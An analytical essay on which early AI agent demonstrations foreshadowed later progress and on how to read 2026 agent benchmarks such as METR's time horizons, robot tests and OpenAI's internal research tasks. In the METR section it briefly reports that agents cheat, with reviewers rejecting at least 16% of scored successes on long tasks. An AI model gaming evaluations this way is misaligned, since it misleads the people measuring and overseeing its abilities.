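MC-AIXI's Pac-Man score also rose as experience grew a hundredfold and search tenfold. That was a wider range than TD-Gammon's fourfold increase in hidden units, so the range alone cannot explain why TD-Gammon's approach had the better future. The problem was that MC-AIXI's observations stayed at 16 bits each. Its curves showed how more practice and search would affect an agent that received a few well-chosen facts, but not how they would affect one that had to make sense of a screen. Plotting the score against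 the size of the observation would have helped to show that.

The largest version of GPT-3 was 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and all versions read ordinary text, the form most later tasks would also take. Gato's scaling curve covered a 15-fold range of model sizes and mainly measured how well a network could imitate tasks it had trained on.

A careful reader could have drawn the distinction about input in 2011, when Veness and colleagues wrote that it was unrealistic to expect their version to handle images or audio. Asking about the input therefore need not be an excuse invented afterwards to dismiss an awkward case.

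The lack of a curve showing improvement with scale was a poor reason for pessimism. The original DQN's performance levelled off and AutoGPT had no scaling evidence of its own, yet both ideas progressed substantially after other people replaced parts of them.

### Many tasks, and little built in

Reed and colleagues distinguish between using the same settings for every task and using the same weights. DQN learned 49 games with the same settings, AlphaZero learned three with nearly the same settings, and both methods had productive successors. Veness and colleagues chose MC-AIXI's settings separately for each task. These three cases fit the idea that fixed settings predict later progress. TD-Gammon does not, because Tesauro had shown it on only one game.

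Using the same weights for many tasks should be an even better sign, and GPT-3 supports that, but the number of tasks matters less than how a system does on tasks outside its training. Gato used one set of weights for 604 tasks, far more than DQN's 49, but led to less. Gato had seen expert play on all 604, while GPT-3 could unscramble words and add numbers although nobody had trained it specifically to do either. Vicarious quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage as saying that most progress had been in "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that this need not bring general systems any closer. DQN and AlphaZero are such approaches. Brundage was right that they did not amount to general systems, although AlphaZero's way of learning later helped to improve one.

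Sutton's "bitter lesson" implies that a demonstration with little hand-built knowledge has better prospects. AlphaZero and GPT-3 fit this, and so does Vicarious, whose program had the most built-in structure of the group and the fewest later systems based on it. MC-AIXI is a counterexample, because its method contained almost nothing specific to any task apart from the choice of inputs. Universe is a stronger one, because an agent that starts with raw pixels and random key presses has about as little built in as possible, and OpenAI's agents made little progress that way.

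The agents that later succeeded at such tasks had a great deal of knowledge about people and websites, but they had learned it from text. It seems to help when a system learns by a method that can absorb more knowledge, although having no knowledge is not itself an advantage.

### A cheap simulator and a clear score

Irpan argued in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning succeeded where experience was unlimited and the reward was hard to cheat. TD-Gammon, DQN and AlphaZero had both features. MC-AIXI also had them, so they did not guarantee progress. GPT-3 had no simulator to generate experience, but it was trained on an enormous supply of text and had a clear score in its prediction loss.

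Whether a task had a simulator and a score better predicted where a method would work next. Researchers later applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, but not to running companies.

Researchers who applied Irpan's conditions to Universe would have expected trouble, because it largely lacked both advantages. Only 100 of its first 1,000 Flash games came with a reward, and OpenAI had to train another neural network to read the score off the screen to get it. The programs also ran in real time, with delays. DQN's 924 hours of practice at one game would have taken 924 hours of running the program, although OpenAI could divide them among dozens of copies.

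### A bottleneck that other research is removing

Agents that use a computer through its screen did arrive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* traces ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, back to Universe and its browser tasks, which OpenAI called World of Bits. The new agent's developers code-named its computer-using part "World of Bits 2". The main change was that they started with a trained language model. Issa Fulford, one of the team, said a model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning can improve it.

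Suppose booking a flight takes ten clicks, with 20 things to click on each time, and the agent earns a reward only if it finishes. An agent that clicks at random succeeds about once in 20¹⁰ (ten trillion) attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. A model that already picks the right item 80% of the time succeeds in 0.8¹⁰ of its attempts, or about one in nine, which is often enough to learn from the rewards.

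Karpathy, who had worked on the browser tasks at OpenAI, told the podcaster Patel in October 2025 that the project had been "way too early" and that the whole field's work on games had been "a bit of a misstep" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Work on robots and simulated bodies changed in the same way. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) has much the same aim as Gato, a single agent for robot arms, navigation, games and computer interfaces, but it starts from an existing model that already handles language and images. In a simulated test of picking up objects, that agent succeeded 83% of the time in places it had not seen before.

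AutoGPT is the best example of this sign leading to a correct prediction. Its main bottleneck was the language model, and GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3. In April 2023, Zvi predicted that the next generation of models would make agents much more robust. OpenAI launched plugins that year to connect ChatGPT with search and other services, and they had the same problem. In The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*, Greg Brockman says they failed because "the models weren't ready".

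A demonstration can benefit from other people's research only if its weak part is replaceable. AutoGPT users could swap in a better model in minutes. MC-AIXI was limited by its predictions, and neural networks were about to make prediction much better, but the context trees it used for prediction were most of what made it distinctive, and replacing them meant writing a different program.

This sign looks the most useful of the eight, but it is also the easiest to project onto the past with hindsight. Karpathy was working on Universe in 2016 and called it premature nine years later. In 2016, language models had shown no trend comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so anyone who hoped that better networks would soon make Universe succeed would have been guessing.

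### Replication, typical performance and excitement

Other people reproduced the main results of TD-Gammon, DQN, AlphaZero and GPT-3, and all four approaches went further. MC-AIXI also had public code and at least one independent version, but this made no difference to its later progress. Replication shows whether a result is real, and without it outsiders waited four years to learn that Vicarious's 90% figure applied to a model tuned to one style. AutoGPT's failures were easy to reproduce in 2023, but they did not predict how well agents would perform two years later.

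The gap between best and typical performance is likewise a better guide to what a system can do now than to what it will do later. People who see a video of selected successes should lower their estimate of the system's current ability, as they should have with AutoGPT and Devin. But GPT-3 typically answered Marcus and Davis's puzzles correctly only about half the time, and its better answers were closer to GPT-4's usual ones. An occasional success shows that a system can do a task at all, and later training may make it reliable. Vicarious is the counterexample, because it got its best figure by narrowing the task, and that figure was no guide to how a broader version would perform.

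Public excitement was the worst predictor of later progress. DQN, AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AutoGPT attracted a lot of it and led to more progress than Universe, Vicarious and Gato, which also attracted a lot. Vicarious, for example, drew investment from Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. TD-Gammon caused a stir mainly among backgammon players and specialists, yet it led to more important work than any of those three. Treating hype as a warning sign would also have failed, because it would have counted against GPT-3 and AlphaZero.

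### TD-Gammon and the missing date

By 1995, TD-Gammon had most of the promising features. Its play improved with network size, other people had reproduced it, and it had learned to play respectably from little more than the raw board. Anyone who concluded that self-play and neural networks would one day master harder games was right, but none of these features could have shown when, and those who expected it soon were wrong by about two decades.

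Predicting a date also requires knowing how much more of a resource the next step needs and how fast that resource is growing. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, guessed that it took something like 100,000 times as much computation as the 2017 work on browser tasks. That is nearly 17 doublings, which would take a little over eight years at the six-month doubling time that Epoch AI estimated for deep learning systems. OpenAI needed about that long. If computation had doubled only every two years, a common rule of thumb for computer chips, the same increase would have taken 33 years.

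This may be part of the reason TD-Gammon's successors took so long. Before the 2010s few laboratories were willing to spend much more on each new experiment, so researchers mostly had to wait for cheaper hardware. They also needed new ideas, such as experience replay and using tree search to train the network, and nobody knows how to estimate a doubling time for those. In 1995 no one could have said how much computation Go would take, and OpenAI was in the same position with browser tasks in 2016.

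### How much nine cases can support

Nine cases are enough to refute a rule that allows no exceptions. MC-AIXI disproves the claim that steady improvement always leads to further progress, and TD-Gammon disproves the claim that a sound method soon leads to it. But nine cases are far too few to show how reliable any sign is. Even if all four demonstrations with some feature had led to progress, a true success rate as low as 47% would produce that result one time in 20.

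Testing eight signs makes this worse. Suppose each sign is worthless and agrees with the outcome of a case half the time, like a coin toss. The chance that a particular sign gets at least seven of the nine cases right is 46/512, or 9%. The chance that at least one of eight independent signs does so is about 53%. We should therefore roughly expect to find a sign that fits seven of the nine cases even if none of the signs predicts progress.

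Whether a demonstration counts as a success also depends partly on how its main idea is described. MC-AIXI and DeepMind's MuZero both plan inside a learned model, one with context trees and the other with a neural network, and David Silver worked on both. MC-AIXI, the main counterexample, led to no later progress if its main idea was context trees, but it was a success about a decade early, like TD-Gammon, if its main idea was planning inside a learned model. Universe could be reclassified in the same way.

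The choice of cases also introduces bias. People still discuss six of the nine cases because they were exciting or led to something, and the other three, Universe, Vicarious and Gato, are famous disappointments. None represents the ordinary demonstration that a few specialists read about and forgot. U-Tree and Active-LZ, the two programs that MC-AIXI outperformed, also learned several tasks by one method, and hardly anyone now asks what they predicted about later progress. The cases are also not independent, since DeepMind built three of them, OpenAI built two, and two of MC-AIXI's five authors later worked on DQN.

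A single cause could explain nearly all of this record, which is the strongest argument against drawing any rule from it. Every method that lasted used neural networks, which became far more capable as computing power grew. The two that did not last, MC-AIXI's context trees and Vicarious's vision program, were not neural networks in the usual sense. Whether a method used neural networks therefore separates those that lasted from the rest at least as well as any of the eight signs. Using this as a rule would have worked badly in the 1990s, when NeuroChess used neural networks and lost almost every game to the deeper-searching GNU-Chess, and it is useless in 2026 because nearly every serious agent uses them. The other features may only have happened to accompany the rise of neural networks, and researchers cannot tell from these nine cases whether they mattered separately.

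Some of the signs have support from outside the nine cases, which is a better reason to take them seriously than the cases themselves. The trend behind GPT-3 came from measurements on many language models of different sizes. The ten-click calculation holds for any agent that learns only from finished tasks. Fixed settings, replication and public excitement have no comparable support as predictors of progress.

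## How to read agent demonstrations in 2026

None of the signs from the old demonstrations can settle by itself whether a new one will lead anywhere. But a reader can avoid many past mistakes by asking about six things:

| Subject | What to ask | An earlier case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many tries were there, and does the figure describe the best, the average or all of them? | AutoGPT's users shared selected successes |
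| Human help | Who chose the inputs, tools and method, and did anyone step in? | MC-AIXI's designers reduced Pac-Man to 16 useful bits |
| Cost | What did it cost, including the failures? | One agent in 2024 cost over 50 times as much as simply asking the model again |
| Scoring | Who or what decided that the agent had succeeded? | "Human-level" for DQN meant 75% of one tester's score |
| Novelty | Had the system, or its developers, seen similar tasks? | STeP's developers wrote in procedures for the test's tasks |
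| Trend | How did earlier versions do on the same test? | GPT-3 came in eight sizes, AutoGPT in one |

The answers about attempts, help and scoring show whether a result was real. The answer about novelty helps in judging whether the ability will transfer to other tasks, and the answers about cost and trend help in judging whether more resources would improve the result and how soon. The last step is to write down a forecast with a date, along with what would show that it was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

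### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the main score is the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a group four times.

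Suppose a model tries each of the four variants six times and makes only one mistake. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries at that variant avoid the mistake, so the group scores 33%, although 23 of the 24 answers were right.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
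| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because most of its errors come from a few questions it gets wrong on nearly every try. Asking such a model again is a poor check because it will usually repeat its mistake. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from inconsistent answers.

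These scores exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers got 91% of the original questions right, and all four were right on only 86 of 136. But the models made different kinds of mistakes from people. Nearly three-quarters of the models' mistakes were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning did little to fix them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-out-of-16 score from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

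### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend for agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It is not the length of time an agent can run by itself, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. For each task, take the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
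2. Run the model on each task six times, and have people review suspicious successes for cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon for 80% success was about five times shorter than the one for 50%. That corresponds to a k of about 0.86. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then complete 80% of eight-hour tasks and 90% of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The last figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few very short tasks to measure 99% reliability.

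The estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week | |

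The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, while Kwa and colleagues estimated seven months for 2019 to 2025. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

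Even specialists have been too cautious about this trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March the result for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that this guess was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her January range.

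### What the horizon leaves out

The individual estimates are rough. In January 2026, METR's revised test suite had 31 long tasks, but only five of them had measured human completion times. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier version had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models. One or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. AI companies also deliberately train models on similar work.

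The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If people need twice as long as estimated for every task, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same.

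However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length, so this objection weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

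Agents also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes. At that rejection rate, a success rate of 50% before review would fall to 42% or less after it.

The most serious objection is to the choice of tasks. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The November update added some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A forecast for this kind of work therefore needs a separate trend, which nobody has yet.

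### Benchmark scores and useful work

METR tested usefulness directly in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* lists this slowdown alongside the rapid growth in time horizons. The two findings are compatible because METR's horizon compares an agent with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, while these programmers knew their own code and its conventions.

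METR published an update in February 2026, using tasks from later in 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back tasks. As a result, the trial probably missed much of the work where AI helps most. METR thought the later tools did speed people up, but it could not say by how much and decided to redesign the experiment. Quoting the first trial's 19% slowdown as a fact about current agents is therefore an underreaction.

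Other comparisons also show a gap between passing a test and doing the job. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) notes that maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests and would have rejected about half. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

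The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that AI capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI's own work on research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also relies partly on Epoch's index, which combines benchmark scores and so has some of the same blind spots.

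Benchmarks thus seem to overstate how useful agents are at any given time, by an amount that depends heavily on the kind of work. They are a better guide to whether agents are becoming more useful, since usefulness has risen along with scores.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

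The result is real. A program checked every step of the proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or its agents to accept it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but that is far easier than checking the proof by hand.

It is less clear how much people helped. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect what the demonstration shows about the agents. They carried a promising approach through a very large amount of difficult work. If they also came up with the main idea themselves, they showed that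 they could choose an approach that nearly everyone else had missed.

If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The cost and the number of failed attempts are therefore important for judging how routine such results could become. Repeating the run with 100 agents and with 1,000 would show how much the number of agents mattered, which a single run cannot show.

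The approach has carried over to other mathematics. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Terence Tao described both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Kelly and colleagues also cite Alpöge's computer-checkable version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

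Agents will probably keep solving famous, precisely stated problems during 2027, and progress more slowly where checking an answer takes experiments or years of experience. This forecast will prove too optimistic if agents stop solving such problems once they have worked through the ones for which people already had a promising approach. If agents are regularly settling major questions in biology or medicine by the end of 2027, and independent laboratories are confirming their answers, the forecast was too cautious.

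### A humanoid robot that cannot do the laundry

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

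The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its headline score was 71.0, which is higher than 61 because the test gives partial credit. Neither number describes a typical task:

| Tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra's full successes |
|---|---|
| Toy piano, abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor, walking to a goal | 40 of 40 |
| Chess move, box to shelf, dishwasher, laundry, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants | 21 of 60 |

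No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. Even the perfect results are less certain than they look, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten trials about one time in 20.

The test covers novelty well, since the scenes were new and the models had to learn from their own practice. The implications for other robots are less clear. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that success depended heavily on how a model was connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Readers therefore need to know which movements the language model controls before comparing scores from two robot tests.

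Simulation also leaves out worn parts, slipping fingers and broken plates, but models have been tested on physical robots too. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

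That is fast improvement, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the models' weakness in visual perception may slow it down. A moderate forecast is that by the end of 2027 the best language models will reliably do most of the ten simulated tasks, and some of them on a physical humanoid. That forecast will have been too optimistic if the models still fail at laundry and dishes in most simulated scenes by then, and too pessimistic if a model can load a washing machine and a dishwasher in nine out of ten unfamiliar real kitchens by mid-2027.

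### Nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the company's agents completed without help 46% of those they were given in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers needed these tasks done, so the report is better evidence of usefulness than most benchmarks. But the company was measuring its own product, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

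The average success rate combines very different results. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The average can therefore rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave them equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned what agents are good at and made four-fifths of the tasks monitoring, it would be 68%. The average can also fall even as agents improve, because people tend to give better agents harder work. A fair comparison between March and October would hold the mix of tasks fixed.

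Whether a 46% success rate saves time depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours per task, a saving of almost 30%. At March's 23%, the saving would have been only 6%. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses time even at 46%. Time spent checking may partly explain why METR's programmers slowed down in early 2025. Computing costs matter too. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

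Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's data contradict forecasts based on METR's trend. One such forecast put the best models' horizon for 80% success at 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, but even the 3.1 hours METR had measured for an early version of Mythos is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

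Task length does not seem to be the only reason the agents fail. On a curve shaped like METR's, agents that complete 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of half-hour ones. OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on 12-minute tasks, so they fail at short tasks more often than the curve implies. Some of those tasks may have been unclear or impossible, as Naam's critics have suggested. Others may have required knowledge of the company that nobody had written down.

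Success at OpenAI's tasks may not transfer to other workplaces, since few have as much code, computing power or staff experience with agents. Progress on the tasks themselves is easier to forecast. The odds of success nearly tripled between March and October, from 0.30 to 0.85. Another rise of that size over the next seven months would bring the success rate to about 71% by May 2027. If the rate is still below 55% then, on the same mix of tasks, this forecast was too high. If it is above 85%, and the code-writing tasks have improved as much as the rest, the forecast was too low.
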